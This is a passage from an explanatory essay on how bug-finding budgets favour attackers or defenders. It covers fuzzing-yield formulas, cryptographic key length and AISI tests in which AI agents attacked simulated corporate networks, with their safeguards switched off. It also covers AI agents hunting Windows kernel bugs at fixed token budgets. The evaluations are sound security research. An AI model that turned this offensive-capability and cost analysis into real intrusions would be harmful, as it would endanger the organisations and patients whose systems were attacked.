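Halving c from 0.03 to 0.015 helps the defender as much as an elevenfold increase in budget, while halving it from 0.75 helps only about as much as doubling the budget. The exponential benefit starts when c is around the level of risk the defender will accept, so a program with many bugs left needs a lot of hardening (such as a move to a memory-safe language) before the defender gets much of that benefit.

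A yield of 0.015 is also very hard to confirm by searching, because it means one new bug in about 67 doublings, and no one can double a search that often. Even if ten doublings, a thousandfold increase, turned up nothing, c could still be as high as 0.3, since a search of a program with that yield would also find nothing one time in twenty. A defender who wants to rely on such a low c needs other evidence for it, such as results from many similar programs or a proof.

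### How far the formula can be trusted

In the Google example, Böhme and Falk expect an attacker with 100 times the defender's machines to find at most five bugs, which matches the formula. For an attacker with twice as many machines, the formula gives 0.75 × log₂3, or 1.19 expected bugs, and about a 70% chance of finding at least one. Their own figure is 15%, which seems to be missing a factor of five. It equals log 2 ÷ log 100, the share of a hundredfold increase that one doubling makes up on a log scale. A yield of 0.15 bugs per doubling would give the hundredfold attacker one bug, not five.

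The formula assumes that both sides use the same tool and that the tool draws its inputs at random, without learning, so the two sides find mostly the same bugs. After twenty doublings at c = 0.75, a defender has found about 15 bugs, and an attacker with the same budget would have found about 14 of those if the program had not been repaired. The 2017 estimate that outsiders rediscover 5.7% of privately held zero-days a year measures something different, but it is so much lower that the formula probably greatly overstates how well a defender does against attackers who use other methods.

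At the other extreme, where both sides find bugs in exactly the same order, an attacker finds bugs the defender missed only by outspending the defender, and the expected number is c × log₂(m/n). With c = 0.75, the defender could keep that number at 0.1 by spending 91% of the attacker's budget, whereas random search required ten times the attacker's budget. An attacker with a hundred times the defender's budget would still expect to find about five. Running the attacker's tool first therefore helps a lot when the two budgets are similar, but hardly at all when the attacker's is much larger.

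The formula also assumes that every fix works and reaches every user at once, and that nobody adds new bugs. Both assumptions make the defender's position look better than it is. But the formula also overstates the attacker's success by counting every bug as one, although many bugs are harmless and the attacker must spend more to turn the rest into working exploits.

### Does it help if both sides spend more?

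Garfinkel and Dafoe reach a more hopeful conclusion for defenders who can spend enough. In their model a program has N vulnerabilities, the attacker makes enough effort to find A of them and the defender enough to find D. The expected number of zero-days is

min(A, N) × (N − min(D, N)) / N

The number of zero-days an attacker can expect is the number of vulnerabilities the attacker finds multiplied by the share the defender has missed. Suppose there are 100 vulnerabilities, each takes one unit of effort to find, and the defender has found 50. An attacker with the same budget gets 25 zero-days on average, and an attacker with a hundred times that budget gets only 50, because there are no more to find. To get one zero-day on average, an attacker needs 2 units of effort if the defender has spent 50, 10 if the defender has spent 90, and 100 if the defender has spent 99, so the defender's last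 nine units increase the effort the attacker needs tenfold.

The model assumes that the two sides' finds are uncorrelated, that nobody adds vulnerabilities, and that each unit of effort finds the same number until none are left. Fuzzing experiments contradict the last assumption. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that even with diminishing returns, growing budgets first help the attacker and then the defender. This is right if the defender can afford to search until almost no vulnerabilities are left. In the hypothetical five-bug program whose rarest bug takes one input in 16,000, an attacker with the same budget as the defender can expect to find 0.18 bugs that the defender missed when each tries 100 inputs, 0.86 at 2,000, 0.37 at 16,000 and 0.02 at 64,000. Once the defender has tried 64,000 inputs, even an attacker with unlimited inputs can expect only 0.02. But if c stays constant as far as anyone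 can afford to search, an attacker with the same budget as the defender can always expect at least c.

This result depends heavily on the shape of the discovery curve. In Lohn and Jackson's curve, 1/t^b, a constant c corresponds to b = 1. As both budgets grow, the attacker finds fewer new bugs if b is above 1 and more if it is below 1. At b = 0.4, their figure for bug bounty hunters, an attacker with the same budget as the defender finds about half as many new bugs as the defender has already found. That is 10 new bugs after the defender's first 20, and 100 after the first 200.

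Lohn and Jackson therefore suggest that for testing before release, a fast tool that soon stops finding new bugs may be better than a creative one that keeps finding them for years. More creative tools could uncover a huge number of vulnerabilities. This is a reason not to build the creative tool, but once attackers have it, a defender gains nothing by refusing to use it.

Jonathan Spring, in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, argues that defenders will never find every vulnerability because the undiscovered ones are "essentially unlimited in practice". He bases this on Rice's theorem, under which no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given non-trivial behaviour. The theorem rules out a universal bug-finder, but it doesn't show that any particular program has unlimited vulnerabilities, and an engineer can still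 prove that one program lacks one kind of flaw. Spring's advice to patch quickly and build systems that can survive a break-in makes sense even if the number of vulnerabilities is finite but very large.

### Tools that help both sides equally

Long before Böhme and Falk, engineers who test safety-critical systems noticed that software needs about 100,000 hours of testing to run for 100,000 hours between failures. Ross Anderson, in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), applied this to attacks. After t hours of testing and repair, the failure rate is about K/t, where K depends on the original code's quality. Adding up K/t over time gives a logarithm, so this is the constant-c law with c at about 0.69 × K.

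Anderson used it to ask whether publishing source code helps attackers more than defenders. Suppose that hiding the code makes every bug five times harder to find. A bug that took ten minutes to find now takes 50, but the defender's tests were also only a fifth as effective and left more bugs behind. In the two-budget formula, hiding the code divides both n and m by five, so the two effects cancel and the ratio stays the same.

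The same reasoning applies to an AI model that makes every bug 100 times cheaper to find. Neither side is better off once both have it. But if the defender has tested only with the old tool and an attacker with the same budget gets the model first, the attacker's expected bugs at c = 0.75 rise from 0.75 to 5. They fall back to 0.75 when the defender spends the same amount again using the model and fixes the bugs it finds. A volunteer who hears about the model six months late is exposed for those six months.

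Anderson's *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* lists three conditions for this balance: bugs are many and independent, people find them at random, and somebody fixes them immediately. None of these quite holds. IBM, for instance, fixed a bug in its mainframe operating system, on average, the eighth time customers reported it. Anderson also compares Windows with Linux. Each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year, but Windows had perhaps 10–20 times as many users, so on the simplest reading of the model it should have been 10–20 times more reliable. He supposes that better code or better bug reports made up the difference for Linux. He may be right, but if code quality and report quality are both free to vary, the model can fit almost any such comparison.

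His most worrying example is a system with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker needs only about 1,000 hours to find one. A defender who tests for a million hours, a thousand times as long, finds about 1,000 bugs, or 0.1% of the total, and the attacker's next search takes only about an hour longer than before. The constant-c law doesn't apply because the bugs are all equally rare, so each doubling of the search finds twice as many as the last. The hidden group of rare bugs in Microsoft's example would behave in much the same way.

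### Fixes that arrive late

An attacker can also let the defender pay for the search, then use the published fix to attack machines that haven't installed it. Lohn and Jackson modelled the race between patching and exploit development. They assumed, based on earlier studies, that about half of machines install a patch within 100 days, and they used a public exploit database to estimate how quickly working exploits appear. In their model, when a vulnerability becomes public before a patch exists, the share of machines open to a working exploit peaks at 41% after 55 days and is still 8.5% after a year.

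Writing patches instantly would lower these figures only a little, because most of the delay is in installation. Installing patches five times faster would lower them far more. If attackers could write exploits instantly, almost every machine would be exposed at the start, and quick installation would do the most to shorten that exposure. These estimates cover the worst cases, since 78% of the vulnerabilities in the data had a patch by the time they became public. The model also treats the speeds of patching and exploitation as unrelated, though a simple flaw may be quick both to fix and to exploit.

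### How much a defender should spend

Economists would object that a defender doesn't need to keep the risk at 10%, or at any fixed level. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002), Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb asked how much a company should spend to minimize the total of its security costs and expected losses. For two broad families of curves relating spending to the chance of a breach, they found that the company should never spend more than 1/e, or about 37%, of the loss it would expect if it spent nothing.

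The two-budget formula fits one of these families. At c = 0.69, the attacker's chance of finding at least one bug is about m/(n + m). A defender who would lose an amount L in a breach should then spend √(L × m) − m on searching for bugs. If a breach would cost $10 million and the attacker spends $100,000, the best search budget is $900,000, which leaves a 10% chance of a breach. If the attacker spends $2.5 million, the best search budget is also $2.5 million, and the chance of a breach is 50%. If the attacker spends $10 million or more, the best search budget is zero, because searching would cost more than it saves. The money would do more good in backups or in storing less data.

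At c = 0.015, the defender does far better. The best response to the same $10 million attacker is to spend about $200,000, which leaves about an 8% chance of a breach.

Gordon and Loeb's rule treats the attacker's behaviour as fixed, but real attackers may move to an easier target or spend more on a valuable one. The rule also counts only the defender's own losses. A volunteer who maintains a software library for handling photos loses almost nothing when a hospital that uses it is breached, so under this rule the volunteer should spend almost nothing on security.

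### Weak links and layers

A hospital relies on many programs, and their yields add up. Fifty programs with c = 0.015 each have a combined c of 0.75. If both sides spread their money evenly, an attacker who spends 100 times as much as the defenders expects to find five bugs across the fifty programs. Removing every bug from one program lowers this only to 4.9.

*Core Collapse* (2026), from the industry group Cloud Security Alliance, describes the general problem as a set of paths to a target, each with several layers of defense. If an attacker has a 10% chance of getting through each of three independent layers, the chance of getting through all three is 0.1%. With 100 such paths, the chance that at least one works is 9.5%. In the paper's example of a company's cloud database, a direct attack succeeds one time in a billion, but stealing a developer's password succeeds about one time in 2,200.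 These probabilities are illustrative, but with odds like these, further spending on the database software would be wasted until the company better protects its developers' passwords.

Anderson describes the economist Hal Varian's analysis of groups whose security depends on the sum of their members' efforts, on the best effort or on the weakest. When security depends on the sum, members do too little because each benefits from the others' work, but security still improves as more people join. Companies that share the cost of searching an open-source library are in roughly this position. When security depends on the weakest effort, a larger group is more likely to include a careless member. *Information Security Economics*, by Anderson and Moore, applies this to programmers and testers. One careless programmer can introduce a vulnerability, while testing depends on everyone's combined effort,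 so a company may do better with fewer, better programmers and more testers.

Adding layers of defense can offset large increases in attacker spending. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, calculates that an attacker needs about L/p^k attempts to reach a small probability L of success, where k is the number of layers and p is the chance that each one fails. With ten layers that each fail 43% of the time, an attacker who makes five attempts has about a 1-in-1,000 chance of success. Six more of these layers would keep the chance at about that level against an attacker who makes over 100 times as many attempts.

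This depends on the attacker learning nothing from one attempt to the next. If each layer stays broken once the attacker gets through it, Lohn's formula gives only about 13 failures before all ten layers are broken, compared with thousands of attempts for an attacker who learns nothing. Defenders can regain the advantage by detecting intruders. In another of Lohn's examples, each of 15 layers takes about 20 attempts to break, and the defender notices 5% of attempts and repairs the damage. The chance that any of 100,000 separate attackers gets through is then under 5%, and doubling the number of layers makes it negligible.

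However, detection doesn't help against the search for bugs, because attackers can study their own copy of a program for months without the defender noticing. They can prepare a way through every layer they can reproduce on their own machines, then access the real target only once. Layers that differ between sites or depend on a secret are harder to prepare for.

### Cryptography, where the defender sets the price

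Encryption carries the idea of a secret layer to its extreme. A key is a random number, and the most basic attack is to try every possible value. Each extra bit doubles the number of values and costs the user very little. Suppose an attacker can test a billion billion (10^18) keys a second:

| Key length | Average time to find the key | With 100 times as many machines |
|---|---|---|
| 56 bits | 0.04 seconds | 0.0004 seconds |
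| 80 bits | 7 days | 1.7 hours |
| 128 bits | 5.4 trillion years | 54 billion years |

Adding seven bits to a key multiplies the work of a brute-force search by 128, which more than offsets a hundredfold increase in the attacker's budget. A volunteer project can use a 128-bit key as easily as a government can.

Defenders have no comparable control over how hard bugs are to find. The user of a cipher chooses the size of the attacker's search in advance, and a properly random key has no easy part to find first. Bugs get into software by accident, some are much easier to find than others, and the defender doesn't know how many there are.

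The protection in the table depends on the attacker having no method much better than trying every key. Nobody has proved this for the ciphers in common use. Cryptographers trust them because many people have tried to break them and failed. A method a million times faster than trying every key would still take about five million years to break a 128-bit key, but one that needed only as much work as trying every 64-bit key would take nine seconds.

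AI models have begun to find better methods. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. It also describes a new attack on a version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, with fewer rounds of scrambling than the real one. Neither attack affected any system in use. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), on a cryptography blog, points out that anyone can check the HAWK attack by running the code for a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme and seeing whether it recovers the key. The AES result is a subtler improvement in speed. A machine-checked proof can help verify it, but an expert still has to check that the theorem proved is the right one.

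On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement that tests of unreleased models at both companies had exposed flaws in part of the cryptography used to secure the internet. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they were there long before the models found them. According to the statement, they pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency, because those standards rely on different mathematics.

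US officials had been less consistent earlier that week. On December 2, the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" in a notice quoted in The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), while three agencies said in a joint notice the same day that they saw no immediate and widespread threat. The labs haven't named the algorithms, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reports that they won't publish their methods. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the new attacks are a millionfold improvement that longer keys could offset or something much worse.

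The labs and the government recommend switching to the post-quantum standards, so everyone again has to install a replacement. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to switch in several years and now plan to do so in the first half of 2027. A hospital with old equipment and no cryptographers will probably take longer, and attackers can record its encrypted traffic now and read it later if an attack becomes practical.

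## Simulated network attacks at rising token budgets

Breunig's case for a spending race began with a test in which AI agents broke into a simulated company network. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, let each agent process or produce up to 100 million tokens per attempt, a limit called a token budget. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. The agents got further as they used more tokens, and Breunig concluded that whoever buys more tokens wins.

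### What a cyber range tests

A cyber range is a simulated computer network for testing attacks and defenses. The main range in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* is The Last Ones, which divides an attack on a company into 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the network has about 20 machines in four sections, and the agent starts with access to it, so it doesn't have to break in from the internet. A second range, Cooling Tower, involves a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

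AISI also uses many narrower tasks called capture-the-flag puzzles, in which an agent has to break into one small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the institute also started building ranges because the puzzles were too simple and too unlike real networks, and left out most of the monitoring that defenders do.

AISI's staff put the weaknesses into The Last Ones, so at least one way through exists, and the score measures how far along it an agent gets. Intruders can often cross a network like this by exploiting reused passwords and badly configured machines. A high score shows that an agent can plan, recover from mistakes and keep going for hours. It is only weak evidence of how many new bugs an agent would find with the same number of tokens in a well-tested program, where nobody knows what flaws remain or how many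 there are.

### Longer attempts succeed more often

In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that success rises roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used per attempt. This result comes from the narrow tasks, not the ranges. AISI and Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, each tested models released before and during November 2025 on some of their private tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, both far more than was usual at the time. When an attempt grew too long for the model's context window, the agent software compressed the earlier part.

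Each doubling of AISI's token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, much as each doubling of a fuzzing campaign finds about the same number of new bugs. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% of the time at 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points for each of 4.6 doublings. The first 5.4-point gain takes an extra 2 million tokens, while a further 5.4 points beyond 30% would take an extra 50 million.

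Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens, and newer models gained more from the extra budget than older ones. AISI warns that it ran too few attempts to estimate the success rates precisely, and that it can't fully separate the model's contribution from that of the software around it. The pattern may not hold outside cybersecurity.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* suggests why performance rises with the logarithm of the token budget. For each of 78 narrow cyber tasks, it compares the fewest tokens any model used to succeed with the time a skilled person would need. The two rose roughly in proportion. Agents need thousands of tokens for something a person can do in one minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. If a test has about as many tasks that take a person one to two hours as tasks that take two to four,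 each doubling of the budget brings about the same number of new tasks within reach. The fuzzing curve has a similar explanation, with rare bugs in place of long tasks. The gain per doubling partly depends on which tasks AISI chose, and it could be quite different for the weaknesses of a real company.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports a later and larger test of ten models on 71 narrow tasks, with five attempts at each task. All ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, but the threshold for improvement was low. A model counted as improving if, between 25 and 50 million tokens, its success rate rose at a pace of at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. With 355 attempts per model, two more successes in that range were enough.

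On The Last Ones, three of the five models McFadyen and colleagues compared were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview, had stopped. By the same definition, one extra step in a single run would have counted as improvement, so neither model can have gained a step between 50 and 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues think Sonnet 4.5 had reached the limit of its ability. Mythos Preview stopped improving near the end of the chain, with some runs unfinished.

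An attacker can also split a budget among several shorter attempts. AISI found that no model finished The Last Ones with less than 30 million tokens, so ten attempts of 10 million tokens each would all have failed, whereas one attempt of 100 million gave the first version of Mythos Preview about a 30% chance. In three tests of programming and mathematics, McFadyen and colleagues found that ten short attempts beat one long one only when the total budget was close to the largest they tried. On a test of command-line work, splitting the full budget ten ways raised the average success rate from 66% to 72%, but Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with the split.

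### Three ranges, April to December 2026

Ranges that no model could finish at the start of 2026 had all fallen by December:

| Results published | Range | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| April | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | None |
| May | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
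| May | Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

In the April test, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. On Cooling Tower, Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the test showed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

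A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported the results for the newer version. The rise from three successes to six could be luck. A model that succeeds 45% of the time would score three or fewer in about a quarter of ten-attempt tests, and six or more in another quarter. Finishing Cooling Tower for the first time is better evidence of improvement.

Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research, was supposed to last longer than the earlier ranges. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that, unlike the earlier ranges, it has no deliberately planted way in. Its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic,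 automatic malware protection, and a separate computer for administrators' most sensitive work, according to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The agent's only guidance was its goal, which was to recover the scrambled password of the main administrator account in the research department.

GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens and $168. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and $429. Both models ran their own experiments on the network's protocols and built or repaired the tools they needed, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. Zero Energy is therefore closer to a search for new weaknesses than The Last Ones is, though it still tests a whole network and doesn't count bugs.

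The models had several advantages that a real intruder might not. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally limit help with hacking, and nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms. A mistake in the router's settings also let the agents fake connections from inside the network, so they could reach protected servers without breaking into the outward-facing machines. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI treats this as equivalent to starting with a foothold in the network, and that the next version of the range will test attacks from outside and inside separately. Zorz adds that the machines lacked patches from September 2026 onwards and that a Windows feature protecting login secrets was off because it didn't work well in the simulation.

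Twelve successes out of twelve don't show that the model never fails, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all twelve attempts about one time in twenty. All the attempts were also on one network, so whatever made that network easy or hard for a particular model affected every run. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* shows a less abrupt change on a separate set of multi-stage attacks, in which GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 27% of the time on average and GPT-6 Astra 59%.

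### Is it proof of work?

The day after AISI published its April results, Breunig argued that security now works like proof of work, a system used by some cryptocurrencies. In proof of work, computers make enormous numbers of guesses at a puzzle, and the owner of the most computing power wins most often. Similarly, he argued, to harden a system, a defender must spend more tokens finding exploits than attackers will spend using them. He estimated that AISI's budget of 100 million tokens cost $12,500 per attempt, or $125,000 for the ten attempts with Mythos Preview. He noted that none of the models given that budget showed signs of diminishing returns.

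He expects programmers to add a third stage after writing and reviewing code, in which agents look for exploits until the money runs out. The time people have limits how fast a team can write software, but he thinks only money limits this last stage.

Breunig's figure, which works out at $125 per million tokens, looks much too high. AISI later put the cost of a 100-million-token run at about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Even if Mythos Preview cost ten times as much per token, an attempt would cost $850. Breunig apparently priced every token at the rate for text the model writes, but most of an agent's tokens are text it rereads at each step, which costs far less.

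He also seems to have misread the returns. If each doubling of the budget adds the same number of percentage points, returns are diminishing, because each further point costs more than the last. This doesn't refute the argument. Under the logarithmic law for bugs, an attacker's prospects depend on the ratio of the attacker's budget to the defender's, so a defender can still face a race even though both sides get less from each additional dollar.

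Salvatore Sanfilippo, who writes as antirez, replied that proof of work is the wrong comparison. Enough guesses at a cryptocurrency puzzle will always produce a solution, but repeated runs of one model over the same code eventually stop finding anything new, and the model's intelligence becomes the limit. His example is an old flaw in OpenBSD that a model can find only by seeing how several small mistakes combine. He says a weak model will never do this, however many tokens it gets. He concludes that the side with better models, and faster access to them, will beat the side with more computing power.

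The range results partly support each of them. Breunig is right that a bigger budget often improves the same model's results, at least up to tens of millions of tokens. But the choice of model matters at least as much. Both versions of Mythos Preview had 100 million tokens per attempt, but only the newer one finished Cooling Tower. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time it completed a run.

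It is harder to show that a weaker model has reached a ceiling. Even a model that succeeds one time in five has about an 11% chance of failing ten times in a row, and AISI says that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. Sonnet 4.5 is better evidence for Sanfilippo's argument, since doubling its budget from 50 to 100 million tokens did not improve its performance on The Last Ones.

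The newer Mythos Preview fits neither account well. Extending its attempts beyond 50 million tokens didn't help, but a fresh attempt had about a 60% chance of success. If outcomes are independent, at least one of two attempts would succeed about 84% of the time. An attacker using that model would therefore do better to restart a stuck run than to extend it. Restarting costs money but doesn't require a better model.

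None of these tests can settle the main disagreement, because nobody spent tokens on defense. To test Breunig's rule, AISI could give a defending agent a budget to attack its own copy of a network and repair what it finds, then let attackers with smaller and larger budgets attack the repaired network. If Breunig is right, the outcome should depend mainly on which side spent more. If Sanfilippo is right, a defender with the better model should hold out even against an attacker who spends many times as much on a weaker one. The weaknesses in AISI's ranges stay the same after every attempt, so the results can't show whether new ones would keep turning up once a defender had fixed the first few. They also can't show whether repeated searches of the same code eventually stop finding new bugs, because that would require counting bugs.

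### When tokens get cheaper

Costs have fallen quickly. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy was 61% lower than its predecessor's. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can be cheaper still. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on narrow tasks as Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier. On tasks that both models always solved, DeepSeek cost $0.28 per task and Opus cost $12.50. A 100-million-token range run with DeepSeek cost an estimated $1.19, though it did not get as far in The Last Ones as Sonnet 4.5.

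Breunig expects the race to continue as prices fall, because the defender will still need to buy more tokens than the attacker. He expects the market value of an exploit to set the amount spent. If breaking into a company is worth $100,000 to a criminal, that would pay for about 1,200 runs at $85 each, or about 84,000 at $1.19. If the company can buy the same model at the same price, cheaper tokens help both sides equally and the dollar cost of keeping up doesn't change.

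This holds only while extra runs are worth buying. When a model breaks into a network almost every time for $168, a criminal has no reason to spend $100,000 on it, however valuable the network is. The company that owns the network can also afford to run the same attack on itself. Its larger expense is likely to be the staff time to change passwords, rebuild servers and check that everything still works, which cheaper tokens don't necessarily reduce.

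Cheaper attacks also make more targets worth attacking. A criminal who expects to make $1,000 from a small clinic wouldn't spend $12,500 to break in, but might well spend $168. Defenders with little money may once have been safe because attacking them cost more than it would earn. They lose that protection as attacks get cheaper, even if their spending falls no further behind the attackers'.

Access can matter more than price for the newest models. According to Thesis9, OpenAI offers the version of GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer restrictions on hacking only to approved security users. In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones in cyber ability, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. A defender with early access therefore has roughly four to seven months to find and fix weaknesses before attackers can run a similar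 model without safeguards or monitoring. This fits Sanfilippo's point about access, but the head start does little for a hospital that takes a year to replace an old server.

### What an undefended network leaves out

On The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, an agent could set off alarms without consequences. A real intruder may have to get through every step unseen. If defenders had a 5% chance of noticing each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, and removed the intruder when they did, an agent skilled enough to complete every step would get through only 19% of the time. Extra tokens could help it plan a quieter route, but they could also lead to more activity on the network, which would give defenders more chances to notice it.

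Detection would also make it harder to retry after a failure. AISI's agents could start again with a clean network each time, so three successes in ten meant that an attacker needed a little over three attempts on average. On a monitored network, the first failure might lead the defenders to close the route that all ten attempts relied on. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends adding active defenders to tests of this kind. Incomplete cleanup can also help a later attacker. In a case the paper describes, one AI model saved time and money by using the progress that a different model had already made in a target system.

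Zero Energy had automatic protection but no human or AI defenders, so AISI didn't measure whether the models could avoid detection or stay in the network afterwards. The network also had no cloud services, no real users and none of the forgotten old systems found in most companies. Thesis9 notes that a small network gives an intruder fewer ways in but also less to search. Real networks may be easier to attack in some respects. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that AI models from four companies reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

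Adding defenders wouldn't necessarily restore the balance, because they can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can, according to Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official whom Martin quotes. An attacker who accidentally crashes a server can move on to another target, but a hospital that lets an agent shut down suspicious machines has to be sure that none of them is keeping a patient alive.

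## AI bug-finding agents tested at fixed budgets

Several research groups have given AI agents equal budgets and counted the bugs they found. These tests are closer to the fuzzing experiments than AISI's ranges are. Some models found fewer bugs with each extra million tokens, but the strongest model in the largest test found more in the last third of its budget than in the middle third.

### Seven models on the Windows kernel

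*Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepBinary, a test of AI agents on 12 parts of the Windows kernel. The kernel is the core of the operating system, and a flaw there can let an ordinary user take over the whole machine. Each agent worked from the compiled program, without the source code. It had a disassembler, which translates machine code into a readable form, and a debugger attached to a test machine that it could crash any number of times. The agent was told the target and asked to find every distinct crash, with no hints about where to look. It had no internet access.

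Each of the seven models made one attempt at each target. An attempt ended when the model had written 3 million tokens, including its reasoning. Reaching that limit took about a day on average. AISI's budget of 100 million tokens also included text the model read, so the two budgets aren't comparable.

For a bug to count, the agent had to supply a program that crashed Windows and explain the cause. Kim and colleagues reran every program on four pairs of fresh machines. GPT-6 Sol then judged whether the explanation fitted the crash and whether the bug was new, treating two crashes as one bug if a single small fix would stop both. GPT-6 Sol was an awkward choice of judge because it was also one of the seven models being tested, but people corrected only 10 of its 334 verdicts, and Claude Opus 5 almost always agreed with it on test cases with known answers.

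Of the 334 reports, 248 described a bug that was new for that model, 28 were duplicates and 58 failed the checks. At most 27 of the 248 bugs had a public fix that the model might have seen in training.

| Model | Bugs in the first two million tokens per target | Bugs in the third million | Total | Cost per bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 73 (51, then 22) | 43 | 116 | $37 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42 | 14 | 56 | $175 |
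| Grok 4.7 | 24 (18, then 6) | 1 | 25 | $165 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17 (10, then 7) | 2 | 19 | $11 |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 8 | 15 | $165 |
| GLM 5.3 | 8 | 5 | 13 | $386 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4 | 0 | 4 | $23 |

The costs cover tokens at list prices, not the test machines or the judging. They are not proportional to the models' ability. DeepSeek, an open-weight model, found a sixth as many bugs as Sol at a twentieth of the cost. Its bugs were also more serious on average than Grok's. At Microsoft's maximum reward for each type of flaw, DeepSeek's 19 bugs would be worth $68,000 and Grok's 25 would be worth $57,500.

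These averages don't show how much the cost per bug rose for some models. If Grok spent at an even rate, each bug cost it about $76 in the first million tokens per target, and the only bug it found in the third million cost about $1,400. DeepSeek's cost per bug rose from about $7 to $35. Sol's rose much less, from about $29 in the first million tokens to $43 over the next two million.

### Why some models slowed down

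Under the fuzzing law, each doubling of the search finds the same number of new bugs. The second million tokens doubles the search, but the third adds only 0.58 of a doubling, so it should find 58% as many bugs as the second. The law predicts about 3.5 bugs for Grok, which found one, and 4.1 for DeepSeek, which found two. With numbers this small, chance could easily explain both shortfalls. Sol doesn't fit the law, since it found 43 bugs instead of the predicted 13.

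Grok submitted 18, 12 and 12 bug reports in the three stretches, but only one of the last 12 was a new bug. It ran about 1,400 tests on the target machines and spent 65% of its tool calls analyzing code. Sol ran about 13,300 tests and crashed Windows 431 times. Grok's tests crashed Windows 4% of the time, the highest rate of the seven, so it may have found fewer new bugs later on because it ran so few tests.

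Other models fell behind for different reasons. GLM ran nearly as many tests as Sol but got only 76 crashes. Kimi got 129 crashes, more than twice as many as Grok, but ended up with fewer bugs. Ten of Kimi's programs took too long to build when the judge reran them.

Unexamined code accounts for few of the missed bugs. The 248 findings came from 154 functions (named blocks of code), and each model examined between 47% and 89% of these. GLM examined 113 of them and reported bugs in 13. This is DeepBinary's best evidence for Sanfilippo's proposal that model ability sets a ceiling on bug-finding, since a model that can't recognize a flaw won't find it by reading more code.

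But stronger models sometimes missed bugs that weaker ones found. In one case, six of the seven models examined a faulty function within their first 58,000 tokens and never reported the flaw, while GLM, one of the weakest, reported it after about 600,000 tokens. GLM and Kimi were also still finding bugs late in their runs, with 13 of their 28 coming in the last third of their budgets.

Repeated runs of Sol are stronger evidence against a nearby ceiling on the number of bugs found, at least for that model. Kim and colleagues ran it over the 12 targets eleven times, with different tools and 2 million tokens per target. An average run found 29 bugs that still crashed the September 2026 version of Windows, which was nine months newer than the version searched. Together, the eleven runs found 125 different bugs of this kind, or about 28 more for each doubling of the number of runs. Using different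 tools probably added some variety to the bugs found. Nobody repeated the test with the weaker models.

### Three buggy programs

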